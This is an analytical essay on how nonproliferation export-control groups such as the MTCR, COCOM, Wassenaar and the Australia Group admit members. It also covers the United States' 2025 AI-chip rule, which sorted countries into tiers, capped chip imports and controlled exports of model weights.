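Argentina was developing the Condor II missile, with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, in partnership with Egypt and Iraq. American intelligence concluded in 1988 that each partner was to get 200 missiles. President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, announced the end of the project the following year, despite opposition from air force officers. In early 1993 his government decided to send most of the components to the United States for destruction, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In September, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the United States would sponsor Argentina's membership in the regime if it surrendered all the sensitive material.

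Argentina cancelled the programme three years before it joined the regime, so membership cannot explain much of that decision. NTI points to the collapse of the funding arrangement with Argentina's partners and to new export controls, which made foreign expertise harder to get. The United States also supplied computer and nuclear technology in exchange for ending the programme. The offer of membership better explains why Argentina handed over the hardware instead of storing it.

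Argentina joined too early to benefit from Clinton's policy on launchers and had to give up Condor's civilian version as well. It later began work on a small launcher called Tronador and tested an early version in 2008. According to NTI (2010), Argentina's space agency said it had started from scratch, but FAS reports that Tronador reused technology and facilities from Condor.

Brazil was developing two families of ballistic missiles and a satellite launcher, the VLS. It had already diverted civilian rocket technology to missiles, and it sold weapons to Iran and Iraq. A June 1992 document shows that draft American export rules listed the launcher alongside the missiles (Wilson Center, 1992). The embargo had nearly halted work on the VLS by the time Brazil sought membership.

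Brazil ended both missile programmes in the early 1990s, before it had any firm prospect of entry, so the steps it took just before joining are better evidence of what membership achieved. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil neither had nor intended to produce long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction. The country passed a law controlling missile-related exports and joined that October. Resolution 1540 did not require all states to have such laws until nine years later, so the prospect of admission probably improved Brazil's controls.

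Brazil kept the VLS but got less help with it than it had hoped. Zaborsky's 2004 article *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reports that the United States continued to press Brazil to limit its launcher work. The VLS never put a satellite into orbit. Launches failed in 1997 and 1999, and a third rocket exploded on the launch pad in 2003, killing 21 people.

South Africa had worked with Israel on a ballistic missile and a closely related space launcher. Washington imposed two years of sanctions on South Africa's state arms company and argued that the launcher would never pay for itself. South Africa ended the launcher programme in 1993 and joined the regime in 1995. Its government said it had ended the programme to open the way to membership, which promised better access to sensitive technology, and because it had concluded that the launcher was uneconomic.

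This is the most direct testimony from any of these countries that membership mattered. But South Africa had already dismantled its nuclear weapons, and without them an inaccurate long-range missile had little military value. Citing membership also let South Africa present a sensible budget cut as a concession.

### Russia, Ukraine and South Korea

Russia joined in 1995 and kept its entire missile arsenal, because the United States made an exception for it. Washington mainly wanted to change what Russia exported. In 1990 the Soviet space agency had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to produce them. The United States would let Russia enter the commercial launch market and take part in the International Space Station only if it ended the technology transfer. The two governments signed an agreement on missile exports in September 1993 (White House, *US-Russian Missile Export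 Controls Agreement*, 1993), and Russia promised to send only the engines.

Bowen cites reports that Russia kept transferring the technology after making its promise and completed 60% to 80% of the planned transfers. In late 1995, authorities in Jordan intercepted Russian missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq, and reports in 1997 described transfers of missile plans and components to Iran. Russia denied involvement. Even if it was telling the truth, it had joined without the effective export controls the regime expects.

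Ukraine inherited factories for intercontinental missiles and space launchers from the Soviet Union, along with a stock of Scuds. It agreed in 1994 to follow the regime's guidelines and then sought membership. The United States wanted Ukraine to give up the Scuds, but Ukraine refused and insisted on its right to build new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km, which its arms control treaties allowed. It saw no reason to accept harsher terms than Russia had received.

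The deadlock ended in March 1998, when Ukraine agreed not to supply turbines for a nuclear reactor in Iran and the United States agreed to back Ukraine's application. Ukraine joined that year, probably without having to eliminate its missile arsenal, since Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, still listed it as possibly having missiles above the threshold. In 2005 Ukrainian prosecutors confirmed that smugglers had sent 18 Soviet-built cruise missiles to Iran and China a few years after Ukraine joined. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has developed new long-range weapons, including the Flamingo cruise missile, whose maker gives its range as 3,000 km.

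Joining allowed South Korea to build larger missiles. In 1979 it had accepted a range limit of 180 km in return for American components and technology. It wanted missiles that could reach more of North Korea, and it wanted to develop civilian rockets, but Washington worried about how China, Japan and North Korea would react. When South Korea joined in 2001, a new agreement with the United States let it build missiles up to the regime's threshold (Davenport and Kim, 2021, *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk*).

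That limit held for 11 years, until the United States agreed to a range of 800 km in 2012. In May 2021 the United States lifted the remaining restrictions. South Korea now has a large missile force, which it built as a member of the regime without breaking any of the rules.

### How much difference membership made

Taiwan abandoned a launcher programme with military potential in 1990, under American pressure and with no realistic prospect of joining the regime. Libya agreed to eliminate its long-range missiles in 2003, also without an offer of membership. Pressure could therefore work without the prospect of membership. Giving up missiles also did not guarantee admission. Slovakia eliminated its long-range missiles and is still outside the regime.

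Spector finds that outside events helped almost all of the regime's successes. These events included changes of leadership, better relations between neighbours, the Soviet collapse and many governments' wish to integrate with the West. The regime gave diplomats a recognised standard to invoke when such opportunities arose. Its embargo also raised the cost of building missiles, K in the model, and this probably did more to stop the Condor and slow the VLS than the prospect of membership.

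Whether a country stuck to its decision to give up missiles seems to have depended on the military threats it faced. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa faced no serious threat after the early 1990s, and Spector's 2018 survey lists none of them as holding long-range missiles. South Korea and Ukraine, both members, built such missiles when they felt threatened. Taiwan, a non-member, did the same and deployed a 1,200 km-range cruise missile in 2021.

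None of these countries seems to have built missiles to qualify for membership. Most of their programmes began before the regime existed, and the American condition rewarded states for ending them.

### China's application

China had been a target of the regime since it sold missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. In 1992 it promised in writing to observe the guidelines, after which the United States lifted sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan. It made further promises in 1994, 1998 and 2000. China largely stopped exporting complete missiles above the threshold, but its companies continued to sell parts and production technology to Pakistan, Iran and others. Beijing also complained that the rules restricted the missiles China exported but not the fighter aircraft the United States exported.

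In August 2002 China published a missile export control list that closely matched the regime's own. The regime's chair, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part, and in September 2003 China replied that it was ready to consider applying, according to China Daily (2004). *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, by Kerr and Boese, reported that membership talks began in February 2004. Because the new list came well before the talks, it is only weak evidence that the prospect of membership improved China's controls. American sanctions and diplomacy had also been pushing China toward tighter controls for a decade.

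Zaborsky argued for admitting China. China wanted to launch American satellites again and to join the space station. Its companies would have much more to lose from sanctions once they did business with American partners. Opponents doubted that China would enforce its new rules and feared that it would interpret the guidelines narrowly or obstruct decisions.

Members met in Seoul in October 2004 and could not agree to admit China. An American official said China did not yet meet the group's standards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). In the preceding weeks, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them for missile proliferation. Members avoided discussing the application in depth at the next annual meeting, SpaceNews reported. The application remains under review.

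The Nuclear Suppliers Group had admitted China five months before the Seoul meeting, so China joined one regime and was refused by the other in the same year. Neither decision seems to have changed its exports much. China kept selling reactors to Pakistan after joining the nuclear group, despite American objections. It also kept its new export law after the missile regime refused it, but the United States continued to penalise Chinese companies, including in 2017, for helping the Iranian and North Korean missile programmes.

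### India's entry with its missiles intact

For years, India called the regime discriminatory, and members tried to slow India's rocket programmes. India announced in 2005 that it would follow the guidelines and won President Obama's support for membership in 2010. Italy vetoed India's 2015 application because India had arrested two Italian servicemen, and lifted its objection only after the two governments reached a deal. India joined on 27 June 2016, according to Rediff's *India joins Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016). China, which was blocking India's entry to the nuclear group, had no vote in the missile regime because members had rejected its own application 12 years earlier.

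By 2018 India had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 km. Spector notes that India did not have to eliminate any of its long-range missiles to join, and compares its terms with those for Russia, France, Britain and the United States. But those four are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and India was the first nuclear-armed state outside it to receive the same treatment.

India's entry suggests that members accept established missile programs but require applicants to give up new ones. Argentina and Brazil gave up unfinished missiles, while Russia and India kept missiles they had already deployed. Bowen observes that India and Israel began early enough to acquire Western technology before the embargo, and could later make much of what the regime denied them themselves.

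But several cases do not fit this pattern. Bulgaria, Hungary and the Czech Republic eliminated working missiles inherited from the Soviet era. South Korea had a young programme when it joined and was allowed to expand it. China had a far more established missile force than India but was refused membership because of its exports. Pakistan also has nuclear-armed missiles but has not been admitted.

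The terms of admission seem to depend more on how much a state values its missiles and how much members want it to join than on whether its capabilities are already established. India's missiles carry its nuclear deterrent against China and Pakistan, so India valued them (V in the model) more than anything membership could plausibly offer. Members could admit India with its missiles or leave it outside with the same missiles, and by 2016 the United States wanted it as a partner. A missile programme often becomes more valuable as it matures, so members would appear to favour states with established capabilities even if they had no such rule.

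India's entry, like its nuclear waiver, owed much to its importance to Washington, which few countries could match. A government with a half-built missile might still conclude from India's example that it should finish the missile before negotiating.

### Why admissions stalled

Only three countries have joined since 1998. Ozga observed in 1994 that most states the members would readily accept had already joined, and that the rest were harder cases. Iran and North Korea were the regime's main targets, and Israel and Pakistan would not give up their missiles.

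The consensus rule has also kept out countries that raise no obvious proliferation concern. Ten other applicants, including Romania, Slovenia and Kazakhstan, failed alongside China in 2004, and members again could not agree on any new admissions in 2011. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell who objected or why. Alberque and Wright blame political disputes unrelated to missiles, of which Italy's veto is the clearest example. They also see an advantage in a small group, because its technical experts can work in great detail. A country without a missile industry would add little to that work but would gain a permanent veto.

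Russia's position makes expansion harder still. As chair in October 2021, it called for talks on a legally binding global missile treaty, but other members showed little enthusiasm. It has since bought missiles and drones from Iran and North Korea, two countries whose programmes the regime was trying to contain. These purchases do not breach the guidelines, which govern exports. But Russia can block any admission, as it has blocked decisions in other regimes. Routine work has continued. Members met in Switzerland in 2022 and Brazil in 2023, and their April 2024 update to the control list changed one technical note on iron alloys, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

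### Adherence as a substitute

Israel became an adherent in the early 1990s, after the United States threatened to sanction Israeli companies over missile sales to South Africa and to cut other defence business. Israel ended the cooperation and pledged to follow the guidelines, but kept its own missiles. Its pledge to the United States exempts it from missile sanctions under American law, which was one of the main practical benefits of membership.

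In 2014 members created a formal procedure for becoming an adherent. A government writes to the French foreign ministry, which handles the regime's correspondence, and promises to control everything on the list, including items that members add later. The regime then names the government as an adherent on its website. Only Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had used the procedure by 2022, according to the MTCR's anniversary message that year. Cyprus has since used it too.

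The most likely reason for the low number is that formal adherence offers few benefits. The regime has no observer category, and adherents must accept future changes to the list that they have no say in. A government that wants protection from American sanctions can make a pledge directly to Washington, as Israel did. One that needs controls to comply with Resolution 1540 can copy the regime's list into its own law, as Iraq has done. Estonia and Latvia gave up almost nothing by adhering, because EU law already required them to control the dual-use items. Kazakhstan failed to gain membership in 2004 and still called membership a foreign policy priority in 2009, so it probably regarded adherence as second best.

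As in the nuclear group, members have little reason to take on another veto when a country already follows their rules.

### American drone rules in 2025 and 2026

The United States has meanwhile applied the guidelines more loosely. In 2020, after failing to get the other members' agreement, it relaxed controls on slower drones on its own. This went against requests from close allies, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners, but still excluded production facilities.

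On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration went further, announcing that it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. An American official said the aim was to compete with Turkey and China (Kuramitsu, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department also eased controls on exports of some civilian drones to selected allies and partners (Fenwick, *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones*, 2026). The other members did not have to approve any of these changes, because each government interprets the guidelines for itself.

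Karako supports the new approach and wants to extend it to missiles. He argues that American restraint encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to develop their own drones and missiles, and gave China a market where it sells with fewer conditions. In the model's terms, he is arguing that the controls raised V. The argument is plausible for large drones but weaker for Turkey's best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2. The TB2 carries about 150 kg, well below the Category I threshold, so the regime's strictest rule would not have prevented American companies from selling a similar drone.

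The changes also reduce the value of membership, because Washington now offers some of the most sensitive equipment to countries it considers partners, whether or not they belong to the regime. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the September decision opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. Saudi Arabia is not a member and still has long-range missiles of the kind Argentina had to give up before joining.

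## From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement: alliance, broad membership and the veto

Machine tools, lasers, computers and chips have far more civilian buyers than missile parts do, so restricting their sale costs exporters more. Governments have used two different clubs to control such dual-use goods. COCOM, the Cold War committee, admitted only American allies and gave each a veto over sensitive sales to communist countries. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start and lets each member decide on its own exports. Since 2022 Russia has blocked several new controls there, and other members have adopted matching controls in national law instead.

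### COCOM, a club of allies

The United States and its European allies agreed to form COCOM in 1949, and it began work in Paris the next year. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no founding treaty or published admission criteria. In practice, a country qualified by being an American ally. A neutral country could not get in by building advanced technology, so COCOM gave countries no reason to develop such technology in order to join.

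COCOM kept separate lists for nuclear goods, munitions and dual-use goods. As Ford explains, a member could export the most sensitive items to a communist country only if all the other members agreed. This let the United States stop an ally from taking a contract that Washington had refused to an American company.

The members could also relax the rules for a target country when their strategy changed. Until 1972 they treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. They then treated the two equally, as the United States sought China's help against Moscow, and later created a "China Green Line", a technology threshold below which companies could sell to China without consulting COCOM. By 1983 China counted as a "friendly, nonaligned country". It had gained much better access to Western technology without becoming a member.

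### Easier licences for neutral producers

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were advanced producers but stayed outside COCOM because they were neutral and did not want to join a committee made up mostly of NATO members. Soviet buyers could go to them for goods that COCOM members refused to sell, or use companies there to obtain American goods and send them on.

In 1985 Congress amended the Export Administration Act to give countries outside COCOM an incentive to cooperate. If a country restricted exports about as strictly as COCOM members did, the US government would treat American exports to it like exports to a member. Companies in that country could then buy American technology with less paperwork and delay. By the early 1990s Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland all had cooperating-country status.

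This arrangement judged countries by their conduct and gave those that passed much of the commercial benefit of membership, but no vote. It let COCOM close some of the gaps in its embargo without giving seven more countries a veto. The effect of the reward itself is harder to determine, because the United States could also withhold technology from countries that let it leak to the Soviet bloc.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

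Companies in two member countries, Japan and Norway, committed the worst known breach of COCOM's rules. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale, so the companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment.

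Neither government noticed the sale. COCOM had no inspectors and learned of it in late 1985 from an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange it. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials and investigated seriously only in 1987, under American pressure. A Norwegian inquiry then found that companies in several other member countries had also sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools.

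COCOM could not punish anyone. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two of its executives suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties in a 1988 law. For three years, the law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred both companies and their parents from US government contracts. Japan lengthened the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

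American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, but this is disputed because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The evidence about compliance is clearer. Japan and Norway had strong strategic reasons to keep such equipment from the Soviet Union, but those reasons did not ensure that their customs officers inspected shipments. Japan tightened its enforcement more than three decades after it joined COCOM, following a scandal that threatened its access to the American market.

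### Wassenaar's founders and Russia's promise

COCOM's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1995 governments agreed on a replacement at Wassenaar, in the Netherlands. The founding members included all of COCOM's members and many of the countries COCOM had targeted.

| Position under COCOM | Founding members of Wassenaar |
|---|---|
| Members | All 17 |
| Cooperating countries | Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland |
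| Targets, or their successor states | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Russia, Slovakia, Ukraine |
| Others | Argentina, South Korea |

Western governments no longer expected serious competition from another great power. They were more worried about arms reaching Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and they wanted Russia's help to prevent this. According to Ford, they also hoped that taking part in such groups would draw formerly communist countries towards Western norms.

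The United States used the prospect of membership to seek concessions from Russia. Ford reports that Russia overcame American reluctance to admit it by agreeing not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium. In 1995 Russia also promised the United States that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, but it withdrew from the agreement in 2000. By then it was a member, and the others could not remove it without its consent. Russia therefore changed its policy in exchange for admission, but part of the change lasted only about five years.

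### Wassenaar's criteria

Wassenaar applies two tests for admission. The capability test is whether a state produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, and the conduct test considers its export controls and its respect for other nonproliferation commitments. An early version of the criteria also mentioned the Lisbon Protocol, under which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, so the conduct test for those three countries included renouncing these weapons.

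The capability factor excludes very few countries, because almost any industrial economy exports some industrial equipment. Luxembourg and Malta are both members. Even so, only nine countries have joined since the founding, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*. They are South Africa, Mexico, India and six smaller states that now belong to the European Union.

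Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales, as COCOM members could, but they still have to agree unanimously on what goes on the control lists. Any one member can therefore stop the group from agreeing to control a machine.

### India inside, China outside

India's entry in December 2017 is the best evidence that Wassenaar's conduct test improved anyone's controls. That April, while seeking admission, India added the group's dual-use goods to its national control list. Resolution 1540 did not require this, because it does not cover conventional arms. The change lasted, and India chaired the group's annual meeting in 2023. India had other reasons to update its list, including better access to American technology, but these are hard to separate from membership because Washington was encouraging both.

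China makes far more dual-use technology than India but is still not a member of Wassenaar. In the 2000s it applied to join Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. All three applications stalled over its export record, and China gradually lost interest.

China can affect Wassenaar's decisions even without a vote. Brockmann notes that members treat an item's availability from countries outside the group as an argument against controlling it. As Chinese companies produce more advanced technology, members have a weaker case for restricting their own. Admitting China would help only if it agreed to restrict the same goods, and membership would give it a veto over controls that several members want mainly because of China.

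### The Australia Group's narrower membership

The Australia Group has never admitted Russia or China. Unlike Wassenaar, it treats all its criteria as mandatory, including membership of the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. India, which joined in January 2018, was still the newest member at the end of 2023.

Leaving large producers out of a chemical export-control group does less harm than leaving them out of Wassenaar would. Russia and China belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and restricts trade in some of the ingredients. No treaty does the same for chips or machine tools.

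The Australia Group's members probably find it easier to agree because their political views differ less. At its June 2023 meeting, the group added dipropylamine, a chemical weapons ingredient, to its control list and published a statement. The nuclear and missile regimes could not agree on public statements that year. But Brockmann points out that even the Australia Group's members often struggle to agree on admitting new members or on controlling an item for the first time.

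### Russia's obstruction after 2022

Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has used the consensus rule against the other members in all three. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that in 2023 Russia prevented agreement on public statements and on who would chair future meetings. Russia found few countries acceptable as chairs, and Brazil ended up leading the nuclear and missile groups at the same time.

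In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of chip-printing machines, planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister warned that members were unlikely to agree to the proposal and that Russia might block it.

Controls on quantum computers and advanced chips would have been most useful if every major supplier had adopted them quickly. Quantum computers may eventually break widely used encryption, and advanced chips go into weapons and military computing. Russia had an obvious interest in blocking the controls, as its army was seeking foreign electronics that Western governments were trying to cut off. It could veto them because it belonged to Wassenaar, whereas COCOM's members had shared an adversary outside the group.

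Despite the veto, members agreed in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, to control supersonic flight technology and a type of quiet electric motor for submarines. They made further changes in 2023. Russia was not responsible for every delay, since changes to the regimes' lists often took two to four years even before the war. Most of the public evidence comes from frustrated governments, but Russia seems to have blocked some of the most strategically important proposals and let many of the technical ones through.

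### Matching national controls

Some American experts and former officials have called for a new regime without Russia. Ford suggested in 2022 that like-minded countries form smaller groups alongside the existing ones. Countries would have to agree on a new regime's members and rules, and no such regime has emerged. Governments found it easier to take proposals they had already discussed in Wassenaar and write them into their own laws.

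By the summer of 2024 Spain, France, Britain and Canada had all introduced similar export controls on quantum computers. The texts were close enough to show that officials had coordinated them. The French, British and Canadian rules all covered machines with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and set matching limits on error rates.

The United States followed on 5 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, announced worldwide controls in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). The controls covered quantum computers, some chipmaking machines, equipment for printing metal parts, and the technology for an advanced type of transistor. The new rule required a licence even for exports to close allies, but under an exception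 called Implemented Export Controls, American companies could sell a controlled item without applying for a licence to countries that had equivalent controls of their own.

Countries qualify for the exception item by item. Eight qualified for at least one item when the rule took effect. By December the total was 14, according to BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

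| Date in 2024 | Countries added to the exception | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain | 8 |
| 17 September | Denmark, Finland | 10 |
| 1 November | Norway | 11 |
| 2 December | Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovenia | 14 |

All 14 countries qualified for quantum computers. Only Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway qualified for every item on the list, including the machines for printing metal parts.

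The United States revived the method it had used with neutral countries in the 1980s. A country that matches the US controls gets easier trade but no vote. Washington alone decides which countries qualify, so no other government can block a country's entry. Countries have no reason to build a quantum computer to qualify, because a country that makes none can still adopt the control.

It is less clear whether the exception persuaded any government to tighten its rules. Several of the first eight had acted before the United States announced it, and the six that followed within three months were probably already preparing to. The savings were also modest. When BIS confirmed the September additions in October, it estimated in *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) that the change would reduce paperwork by 50 submissions. The exception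 probably did more to spare allies the inconvenience of the new American rule than to persuade reluctant governments.

It also tests only whether a country has a matching control, which is weak evidence of good enforcement. Japan had such a control when Toshiba Machine violated it.

All 14 countries were members of Wassenaar, but most Wassenaar members were not on the list. As of December 2024 it omitted India, as well as South Korea and Taiwan, two of the world's largest chipmakers. Taiwan is not in Wassenaar, and China would strongly oppose its participation if China were ever admitted. But the exception does not require Wassenaar membership, so a country outside the club could qualify if the United States accepted its controls.

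American law still requires the government to propose these controls to the relevant regime. If Wassenaar adopted them, all 42 members would be expected to apply them, including Russia. Until then, companies must follow national lists that may differ in detail, and a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that has not adopted the controls.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

More governments adopted the blocked controls in 2025. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes this to the Russian veto and lists the European Union among the adopters. The EU's decision was a considerable change because its common control list had mainly followed the regimes. It extended the controls to all 27 member states, including Cyprus, which has never been admitted to Wassenaar.

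Wassenaar continued with less contentious work. In December 2025 members updated the controls on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed-survey equipment, and dropped controls on some temperature sensors that no longer had military importance. They also reviewed pending membership applications but announced no new members, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The next annual meeting, due in December 2026, will mark the group's thirtieth anniversary.

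The United States has become a less dependable partner in both kinds of cooperation. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments. The Trump administration has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. An ally that gives up sales to match an American control therefore risks seeing the United States drop that control in a trade deal.

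Some members of Congress want to push allies harder. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would have the United States work with its partners to apply American restrictions to their exports of chipmaking equipment. US rules already give allies one incentive to match American controls. According to the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, some American licence requirements cover equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, but exempt exports from countries with equivalent controls. A government that matches the controls can therefore continue to license its own companies' exports itself. SIPRI notes that some American observers doubt the bill would succeed unless the United States resumes serious negotiations with its partners.

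China has expanded its own export controls, mainly on critical minerals and the technology to process them, and has used these controls against the United States, Japan and European companies. SIPRI suggests that regime members review China's old applications to join, hoping that closer involvement would bring its controls back towards the agreed lists. The idea is reasonable for chemical, biological and missile technology, where China shares some of the members' interests. It is much less promising for Wassenaar, whose members already cannot agree on chip controls with one rival great power, Russia, among them.

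Membership is also losing some of its commercial value. On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5, which receives the most favourable licence exceptions available, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). BIS (2026) cited the country's close military and commercial partnership with the United States and its commitment to effective export controls, but kept licence requirements for advanced computing items, with some exceptions. India had entered the same group in 2018 after joining three of the four regimes, whereas the Emirates belong to none of them, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

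## The 2025 US rule that sorted countries into tiers for AI chips

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips mainly through its own law, without waiting for the supplier regimes to agree. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration sorted every country into three groups and limited how much AI computing power the middle group could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It has since negotiated large chip sales with individual governments, and in November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five countries from which it thinks chips are likely to leak.

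### Three groups of countries

The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places without controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for shipments to any country, with exceptions.

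| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence and no cap for companies based in the group |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national cap, with ways to get more |
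| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licences normally refused |

The location of a company's headquarters mattered as much as the chips' destination, so a Malaysian company building a data centre in Australia would still have needed a licence.

A company based in the top group could get a single authorisation to build data centres in middle-group countries too. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside the top group and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

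### What Malaysia could have imported

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much calculation a chip can do. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the limits into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with a TPP of about 15,830.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to BIS but no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,699 |
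| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 49,901 |
| Ordinary licences, after government assurances | Up to 1,580 million for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 99,802 |
| A "validated" company | 5,064 million per company by 2027 | 319,874 |

Malaysia could have imported about 470,000 H100s by using all of these routes. With government assurances, ordinary licences would have allowed 99,802 by the end of 2027. One validated Malaysian company could have installed another 319,874, which would not have counted against the national cap. Ten universities each buying the maximum small order every year would have added 50,970, slightly more than the country's basic cap.

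An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so these chips would have used about 660 megawatts. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia would have 3,500 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced AI chips. To fill the rest, Malaysia would have needed more validated companies or American and allied cloud providers. CSIS expected most data-centre owners to lease to the cloud providers, because owners with large loans could not afford to leave their buildings empty while waiting for approval.

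The caps fix total computing power, so they allow fewer chips as chips get faster. CSIS also describes them as shrinking over time, since 49,901 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. A country with a fixed amount of computing power falls behind as others expand. BIS intended this, and set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

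To be validated, a company needed a record of good physical, cyber and personnel security, or a credible plan for it. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, avoid ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and give BIS a list of its customers twice a year. A government seeking a higher cap faced a much less specific condition. It had to assure Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests.

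### Controls on model weights

The rule also contained the first export controls on AI model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards.

The rule controlled exports of a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. BIS would normally refuse to license exports of these weights to companies based outside the top group. Companies based in the top group could store the weights in any country not under embargo, provided the facility was secure enough. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

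The controls also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules. An Indian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights abroad, unless it published them. CSIS thought this exemption would encourage middle-group countries to develop open models. But it said most of them would have to rent the computing power for a model that large, and a cloud provider might not trust a promise to publish the weights afterwards.

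### Who qualified for the top group

BIS gave two criteria for the top group. The government had to have taken measures to prevent diversion, and the country had to have "an ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion tests the government's conduct, but the second is vague enough to cover a country's capabilities, its alliances or both. In the passage on model weights, the second criterion is economic benefit instead.

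Alliances with the United States explain most of the list. Twelve of the 18 foreign countries on it belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are longstanding American partners. But the list left out 19 other NATO members, including Poland and the Baltic states, and included Ireland, which is neutral.

Export controls explain some of the rest. Membership of the supplier regimes explains little, since Poland belongs to all four and was still left out of the top group. Qualifying for BIS's 2024 licence exception for countries with matching controls explains more. Of the 14 countries that had qualified by December, all but Slovenia entered the top group a month later. Belgium, Ireland, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan entered it without having qualified.

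South Korea and Taiwan were probably in the top tier because American companies depend on their chip industries. But technological capability was neither necessary nor sufficient, since New Zealand was in the top tier without making advanced chips, while Israel and Singapore were in the middle tier despite their strong technology industries. CSIS infers that Washington also wanted governments whose enforcement matched its own, and suspects that it worried about chips being diverted through some East European and Southeast Asian partners. BIS did not explain its decisions country by country, so Poland could not tell which criterion it had failed.

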